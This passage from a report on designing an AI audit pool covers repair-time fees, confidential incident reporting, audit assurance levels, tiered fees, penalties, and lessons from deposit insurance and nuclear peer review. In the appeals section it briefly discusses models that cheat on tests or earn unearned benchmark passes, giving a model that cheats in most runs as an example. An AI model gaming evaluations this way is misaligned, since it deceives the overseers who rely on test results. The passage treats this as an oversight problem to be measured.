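Charging members according to how quickly they fix faults avoids some of these problems. A member might pay nothing for a fault it fixes within 30 days and a rising amount after that, regardless of who found it. Finding faults then costs members little, and the charge depends on repair time, which they can control. However, if the 30 days start when a member reports a fault, the member can avoid the charge by delaying the report until the fix is ready. The period should start when the fault first appears in the member's own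 records, and auditors should sample those records to check the date.

If charges depended only on repair, a developer that caused a serious incident every month and fixed each one promptly would pay almost nothing. The pool should therefore keep a modest charge for serious incidents that harm outsiders. For minor incidents, it could again follow workers' compensation. When setting an employer's premium, most American states count only 30% of the cost of a claim that involves medical treatment but no lost wages, which gives employers less reason to hide small injuries.

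These calculations all leave out the effect of publicity. If E would lose contracts worth millions by disclosing an incident, a discount on its audit fee won't persuade it to disclose. Confidential reporting addresses this problem more directly, and aviation has the longest experience with it. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of errors and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons.

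The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also gives some protection to people who report. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within 10 days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it learns of the violation some other way. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot with a recent earlier violation can't use it.

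The system has collected more than two million reports, so people evidently trust it. But its reports can't be used to measure how often errors happen, because nobody knows what share of errors people report. An audit pool therefore can't use the same reports for both learning and pricing. Near misses should go into a confidential channel that never affects the fee, while serious incidents should go into the record, with a credit for prompt reporting. The agreement has to define "serious" carefully, because members will want to put embarrassing cases in the confidential channel.

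### Appeals and custody of the data

A member that disputes its rating should be able to see the evidence, including the full record of any test run that counted against it. Many disputes will be about definitions. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* separates deliberate violations from unearned passes that show too little evidence of deliberate exploitation, and a developer will argue that its cases belong in the second group. Someone other than the original tester should decide the dispute. Until then, the member should pay the disputed fee into a separate account so that it gains nothing by delaying.

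Members should also be able to ask for a retest, but the pool should combine the new result with the old one. Suppose a model cheats in 60% of runs and each test has five runs. The model has about a 9% chance of cheating no more than once in a single test. If the developer could take the test five times and keep the best result, the chance would be 37%.

The people who set fees shouldn't hold the confidential reports. When the FAA launched its own reporting programme in 1975, pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the next year as a neutral party. A pool could use a separate body to hold the reports and pass only the agreed rating data to the staff who calculate fees. Members could see their own files but not their competitors'.

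Removing names won't hide much in a pool of five, since a description of the model or the accident may be enough to identify the developer. Except for urgent warnings, the separate body could wait several months and combine similar cases before publishing. The body can't match the legal protection in aviation, where federal rules stop the FAA from using the reports to punish the people who filed them. A court could order a private pool to hand over its files, so a government that wants candid reports from AI developers would probably have to protect those reports by law.

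## Setting tiers, fees and penalties

A pool of five developers won't have enough data to price each member's risk exactly. Tiered pricing is a rougher alternative that divides members into classes with different fees, audit depth or public marks. Classes are easier to explain than a formula, but a pool has to decide what they measure.

### What a tier can measure

A pool can sort developers by size, safety record or audit depth, and it can publish a label for any of these. In the invented pool, E is the smallest member, has the worst record and needs the deepest audit. If the pool published only "E: tier three", customers couldn't tell whether the tier referred to E's size, record or audit depth.

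The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress that would license private verifiers, sorts developers into three tiers by size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. It is "large" if it also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. The thresholds for "very large" are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Every frontier developer must publish reports on its new models. Large developers must also have a yearly audit, and very large ones must do both and retain a licensed verifier.

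A developer's safety record has no effect on its tier. A developer with $40 million in revenue would be exempt from the yearly audit even if it had a serious incident every month, while a very large company would always need a verifier, however good its record.

One advantage of size is that accountants can check it. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that cyber insurers have controlled their overall losses using crude measures such as company size, scale of deployment and economic sector. Premiums based only on these don't reward care, but they rise as a company does more, which discourages excessive activity.

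### How deep an audit goes

The four-level scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits sorts them by depth. They call the steps AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; anything the company hides |
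| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to models' inner workings, internal records and staff | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, training data and safety decisions | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
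| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest, for example, counting a company as "most advanced" if in the past year it produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year with some investment, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in 2027.

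These levels describe how thorough an audit is, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Suppose a light audit finds 30% of serious faults and a deep one finds 90%. A developer with two known faults after a light audit and one with six after a deep audit would then each probably have about seven in total. Customers would prefer the first developer if they compared only the number of known faults, or the second if they treated the depth of the audit as a safety grade. A public mark should therefore give the depth and the findings separately.

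AAL-3 also requires that payment come from a source other than the companies under audit. A fund that a pool's members pay into may not qualify, even if no member controls it. A pool could not advertise AAL-3 audits until this question was settled.

### Letting developers choose

If a pool can't tell clean members from risky ones, it could offer several options and let members sort themselves by what they choose. In 1976 the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed how this could work in insurance. Insurers offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low price. Customers who expect to make many claims buy full cover, while the others accept partial cover to save money. The partial cover has to be limited enough that high-risk customers don't want it.

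An audit pool could offer cover for the cost of investigating incidents. Suppose an investigation costs $10 million. A clean member has a 10% chance of needing one each year and a risky member has a 50% chance, so their expected bills are $1 million and $5 million. Members also dislike uncertainty. If s is the share of the bill that a member has to pay itself, its total burden in millions of dollars is

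fee + s × expected bill + 2s².

The last term means a member would pay $2 million to avoid the uncertainty of the whole bill, but only $0.5 million to avoid the uncertainty of half of it.

Suppose each type pays what its own cover costs the pool. A risky member with full cover pays $5 million. It would switch to the clean members' contract if that contract covered more than about 27% of the bill, so clean members can't have more cover than that. Clean members therefore bear the whole cost of separating the two types. Their burden is $2.07 million, although full cover would cost them $1 million if they could prove they were clean.

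In 1977 and 1978, Hajime Miyazaki, Charles Wilson and Michael Spence developed an alternative in which the low-risk group deliberately subsidises the high-risk group. If the pool has four clean members and one risky one, each clean member could pay an extra $575,000 to cut the risky member's fee by $2.3 million. The risky member then has less reason to switch, so the pool can give clean members 75% cover. The table, in millions of dollars, shows that both types are better off than without the subsidy.

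| Menu | Clean member's cover | Clean member's burden | Risky member's burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two contracts, no subsidy | 27% | 2.07 | 5.00 |
| Two contracts, with subsidy | 75% | 1.70 | 2.70 |
| Full cover for all at one price | 100% | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The subsidised menu saves a clean member only $100,000 a year compared with full cover for everyone at one price. Writing and policing a second contract could easily cost more than that.

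Competing insurers might not be able to sustain any of these menus. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that when high-risk customers are few, the market may have no stable outcome. In the example, a rival could win over everyone on the unsubsidised menu by offering full cover for $1.8 million. Another could then attract the clean members by offering slightly less cover for a lower fee. A single pool avoids this as long as its members have no better alternative.

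The models also assume many customers in known proportions, which is a poor description of a pool of five or six AI companies. If a second member turns out to be risky, the menu becomes almost pointless, because the best subsidised version gives clean members only 33% cover and the subsidy saves each of them about $5,000 a year. The members also know one another and can bargain or leave together, and the first proper audit will reveal much of what the menu was supposed to.

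A more basic problem with letting members choose their audit depth is that risky members may prefer a light audit even at the same price. Charging more for a deep audit gives them another reason to avoid it. The pool has to assign audit depth itself or penalise members that choose the wrong tier.

### Penalties for choosing the wrong tier

Suppose a light tier costs $6 million a year and a deep tier costs $24 million. These are the fees that A and E would pay if each member of the invented pool paid its own cost plus an equal share of the rest. Members declare which tier they belong in, and the light tier is only for those without serious unresolved faults. A risky member that falsely declares itself eligible for the light tier saves $18 million a year.

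The pool runs spot checks in the light tier. They catch a risky member half the time and wrongly flag a clean one 5% of the time. If the penalty is P million dollars, a risky member will choose the deep tier when

6 + 0.5P > 24, so P > 36.

A clean member will stay in the light tier as long as

6 + 0.05P < 24, so P < 360.

The penalty should be near the bottom of this range. At $40 million, false alarms cost a clean member an expected $2 million a year. At $300 million, the expected cost is $15 million a year, which makes the light tier almost as expensive as the deep one.

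Accurate checks matter more than harsh penalties. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens as the checks catch fewer risky members while the false alarm rate stays at 5%.

| Chance of catching a risky member | Lowest penalty that deters it | Clean member's expected loss at that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 72 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 180 | 9 |
| 5% | 360 | 18 |

In the last row, the checks flag clean and risky members equally often, so no penalty can separate them.

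A second opinion makes false alarms much rarer. Suppose the pool penalises a member only if another team, working independently and with the same error rates, also flags it. The chance of a penalty is then 25% for a risky member and 0.25% for a clean one. The penalty has to double to $72 million, but the clean member's expected loss falls from $1.8 million to $180,000. Most of this benefit would disappear if both teams used the same faulty test.

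The calculation leaves out other reasons to avoid a deep audit. If the audit would also delay a release and cost the developer $12 million in sales, a false declaration is worth $30 million, and the penalty has to exceed $60 million.

A small developer may not have that much money. If the pool can collect only a $10 million deposit from E and has a 50% chance of catching a false declaration, the expected penalty is $5 million. A fee difference of more than $5 million between the two tiers would then tempt E to lie. Suspending E's public mark would add to the penalty, but only if the mark brings in business. The penalty should be for the false declaration, not the underlying fault, or members will stop looking for faults.

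### What American banks pay

Deposit insurance has the longest public record of moving from a flat fee to tiers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charges banks for a fund that repays depositors when a bank fails. For nearly 60 years it charged every bank the same rate (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*, 2020). Around 1990 the FDIC warned that cautious banks might be paying for the excessive risks of others, and that banks that exploited this subsidy would grow faster than those that didn't. In 1991 Congress ordered the FDIC to base its rates on risk.

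The table shows the main rates since then, before adjustments, in cents per $100.

| Period | Safest banks | Riskiest banks |
|---|---|---|
| Original flat rate | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 1993–95 | 23 | 31 |
| 1996–2006 | 0 | 27 |
| 2007–08 | 5 | 43 |
| 2009–11 | 12 | 45 |
| 2026, established small banks | 5 | 32 |
| Proposal of June 2026, same banks | 3 | 30 |

Until 2011 the rates applied to domestic deposits. They now apply to a broader base, so the later figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The two most recent rows come from Chris Summers of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

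The FDIC's first tiers divided banks into nine classes by capital and supervisory rating. Safe banks still heavily subsidised risky ones, because the riskiest class paid only about a third more than the safest but failed far more often. In data from 1985 to 2000, the FDIC later found that 28.84% of banks in the riskiest class failed within five years, about 37 times the 0.77% rate in the safest class.

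This was partly deliberate. The fund needed money after the bank failures of the 1980s, and most banks were in the safest class, so that class had to pay a lot. The FDIC also feared that charging weak banks enough to match their risk would make them fail. It kept the same policy in 2007, when it set rates for the riskier classes well below the historical cost of their failures.

From 1996 to 2006 the FDIC's tiers had little effect, because the law stopped it from charging well-run banks once the fund reached its target. About 95% of banks paid nothing. By 2005 more than 1,100 new banks held $262 billion in deposits and had never paid a premium. An audit pool could make the same mistake by waiving its members' fees after a few quiet years.

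In 2007 the FDIC merged the nine classes into four because several had similar failure rates and some had almost no banks. It also began to vary fees within the safest class. Banks in that class that were less than five years old paid its highest rate, because new banks had failed more often. Under a credibility formula, a new member of an audit pool would instead pay the average fee until it had a record.

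The FDIC considered what its measures would encourage. It used capital partly because a weak bank could raise more and get an immediate discount. For small banks in the safest class, it estimated the chance of a worse supervisory rating instead of the chance of failure, because few banks had failed recently. It left out reserves for bad loans so that banks wouldn't cut them to save on premiums. An audit pool has good reasons to copy all three choices. Serious AI incidents are rare too, and a fee that rose with a developer's spending on repairs would discourage repairs.

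Some evidence suggests that the tiers changed what banks did. *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* (Shoukry, 2020) studied a period when premiums changed for different banks at different times. The premium differences gave banks strong incentives to curb moral hazard but also caused distortions, including regulatory arbitrage, in which companies rearrange their business to get better treatment under the rules. In the mid-1990s, for example, the FDIC ran two funds and cut rates in one before the other, which gave institutions a reason to move deposits to the cheaper fund.

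The June 2026 proposal would give large banks a discount of up to 1 cent per $100 for taking steps to share information that would help if they failed, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The proposal would also move 76 banks from the large class to the small one and adjust the size threshold for inflation every four years. A pool with size tiers would need to review its thresholds much more often, because AI spending grows far faster than prices.

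The FDIC could check whether its risk classes predicted bank failures because it had data on thousands of banks and hundreds of failures. An audit pool with five members has too little data of its own to run the same check.

### Peer review in nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American operators set up after Three Mile Island and fund themselves, is closer in size and purpose to an audit pool. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the operators oversee INPO but have given it the authority to press individual members to change. Each operator remains solely responsible for the safety of its own plants.

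When INPO finds a large enough gap at a plant, through a peer review or its monitoring, it writes up the gap and its causes as an "area for improvement" and works with the plant to close it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). It also reports on events across the industry and recommends what other plants should do.

INPO's inspections help set premiums at the operators' mutual insurer, but no public schedule seems to show how much a better assessment lowers them. Access to insurance may matter more than its price. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, writes that getting insurance for a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible.

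An AI pool could use the same incentive if an insurer agreed to cover only the pool's members. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough insurance, so they might value the offer. It would have less effect on companies like Google and Microsoft, which insure themselves through subsidiaries.

### Why certifiers hide rejections

Developers may also care more about a tier's public mark than its fee. A pool that offers a demanding mark and an easier one must decide whether to publish the names of applicants that fail. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) study why most certifiers don't in *Fear of Rejection?*. Their main example is academic journals, which almost never disclose which papers they rejected.

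In their basic model, sellers don't know how good their products are. They can go straight to the easier certifier, or try the demanding one first and go to the easier one if rejected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of developers are excellent and half are acceptable. Sales are worth $100 million to a developer that buyers know is excellent, $40 million to one they know is only acceptable, and $70 million to one whose quality they don't know. A rejection delays sales, which lowers their value by 10%.

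If every developer goes straight to the easier certifier, each gets $70 million. But a developer that tries the demanding certifier first has an even chance of passing and getting $100 million. If it fails and nobody finds out, it gets $63 million from the easier mark after the delay, so it expects $81.5 million. The others will do the same. Buyers then realise that every developer with the easier mark has failed the harder test, and that mark is worth only $40 million, or $36 million after the delay. Each developer now expects $68 million, less than the $70 million it would get if none of them tried the demanding certifier.

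If the demanding certifier had to publish its rejections, a developer that tried it would expect only $68 million from the start. Developers could then all stay with the easier mark and get $70 million each. In the model, such a rule never makes sellers worse off, provided they settle on the outcome that suits them best. But buyers can end up knowing less, because fewer products go through the demanding test.

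Certifiers hide rejections because each applicant prefers secrecy. A demanding certifier with market power has another reason to hide them, because secrecy makes its rivals' easier-to-earn certifications look worse.

Detailed grades avoid the problem. If one certifier immediately published how good each developer was, each developer would expect $70 million minus the cost of grading, which is more than $68 million if grading costs less than $2 million per developer. Farhi and colleagues find that detailed grades are more likely when they are cheap, when sellers are in a hurry, and when sellers don't lose much by revealing their quality.

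The model assumes that nobody buys uncertified products, but AI companies sell plenty of them. It is still a good argument against a pool that sells "gold" and "silver" marks and keeps failed applications secret, because customers would soon assume that silver members had tried for gold and failed. Publishing detailed findings for every member would serve customers better, and the pool has already paid for the audits.

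### What extra tiers cost

Each new tier also reduces the savings that justify a pool. Suppose $12 million of the invented pool's $20 million in shared costs serves every member, and the other $8 million covers tests and trained staff for a single tier, so each added tier costs another $8 million. With one tier, every member pays $4 million. If A, B and C form one tier and D and E another, A, B and C pay about $5.1 million each, and D and E pay $6.4 million each. If E has a tier to itself, it pays $10.4 million.

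The only member of a tier also can't stay anonymous. The FDIC restricts disclosure of a bank's risk class, partly because the class draws on confidential supervisory ratings, and individual banks are hard to identify in a class of several hundred. In a pool of five, published accounts showing one very large fee would probably reveal which member paid it. Customers may then avoid that developer long after it has fixed its faults, so the pool should publish the date of each finding and whether the fault is still open.

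### Keeping the riskiest member in

A high fee can drive away the developer that most needs an audit. In the hypothetical pool, developer E adds $20 million to the bill, and its full fee is $24 million. Suppose again that E refuses to pay more than $15 million.

If a law made membership compulsory, E couldn't threaten to leave and the pool could charge it the full fee. Trout would prefer AI companies to set up a mutual insurer. If they don't, he thinks the government could require cover for catastrophic risks and more or less force insurers to offer it through a joint pool, although premiums would be higher and relations more hostile. Under a compulsory scheme, E would still be short of money and might cut its safety staff to pay the fee. A law with size thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act also might not apply to a developer as small as E.

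The pool could instead cap E's fee at $15 million, which would cost the other four $5 million a year more than if E left. But a cap removes E's reason to improve. E's fee wouldn't fall until its individual cost dropped from $20 million to below $11 million, and another expensive incident wouldn't raise the fee. It would be better to limit how much a fee can rise in one year and carry the unpaid part forward.

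Public money could cover the extra $5 million, and a $9 million grant would let each of the other four pay only its own cost plus $4 million. But developers have a reason to understate what they can afford, so the funder should see E's accounts.

For a voluntary pool, a fixed grant is probably the best of these, with a limit on yearly increases as a fallback. The case for compulsion is much stronger for developers whose models could cause a catastrophe, because they should not be able to refuse an audit over its price.

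### How many tiers to have

A designer could work through the decision in this order:

1. Charge each member directly for the work it causes. This already makes fees differ, and it may leave nothing for fee tiers to do.
2. Set each member's audit depth according to the harm its models could cause and how far auditors can trust its records. Don't let the member choose a lighter audit to save money.
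3. Add a fee tier for safety records only if the evidence separates members clearly. If two classes have similar rates of incidents and slow repairs, merge them.
4. Recalculate the shared costs with the extra tier, and reject it if any tier would have only one member.
5. Work out the lowest penalty that would deter a false declaration. If members can't pay it, or false alarms would cost clean members too much, narrow the gap between the fees or improve the checks.
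6. Ask whether the riskiest member would stay at its new fee, and find outside money before the fee takes effect if it wouldn't.
7. Publish the scope, depth and findings of every audit, but keep the fee class confidential.

A pool of five or six developers will usually have two audit depths and one set of fee rules. A pool with dozens of members, including small ones, could support more.

The pool should reconsider its tiers if nearly everyone ends up in the cheapest one, as American banks did after 1996, or if members cluster just inside a threshold, for example by moving spending to a partner to stay under a size limit. If spot checks find as many serious faults in the light tier as auditors find in the deep one, the light tier is admitting the wrong members. If a developer leaves as soon as the pool moves it to a more expensive tier, the pool can no longer monitor a member it had just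 decided to watch more closely.
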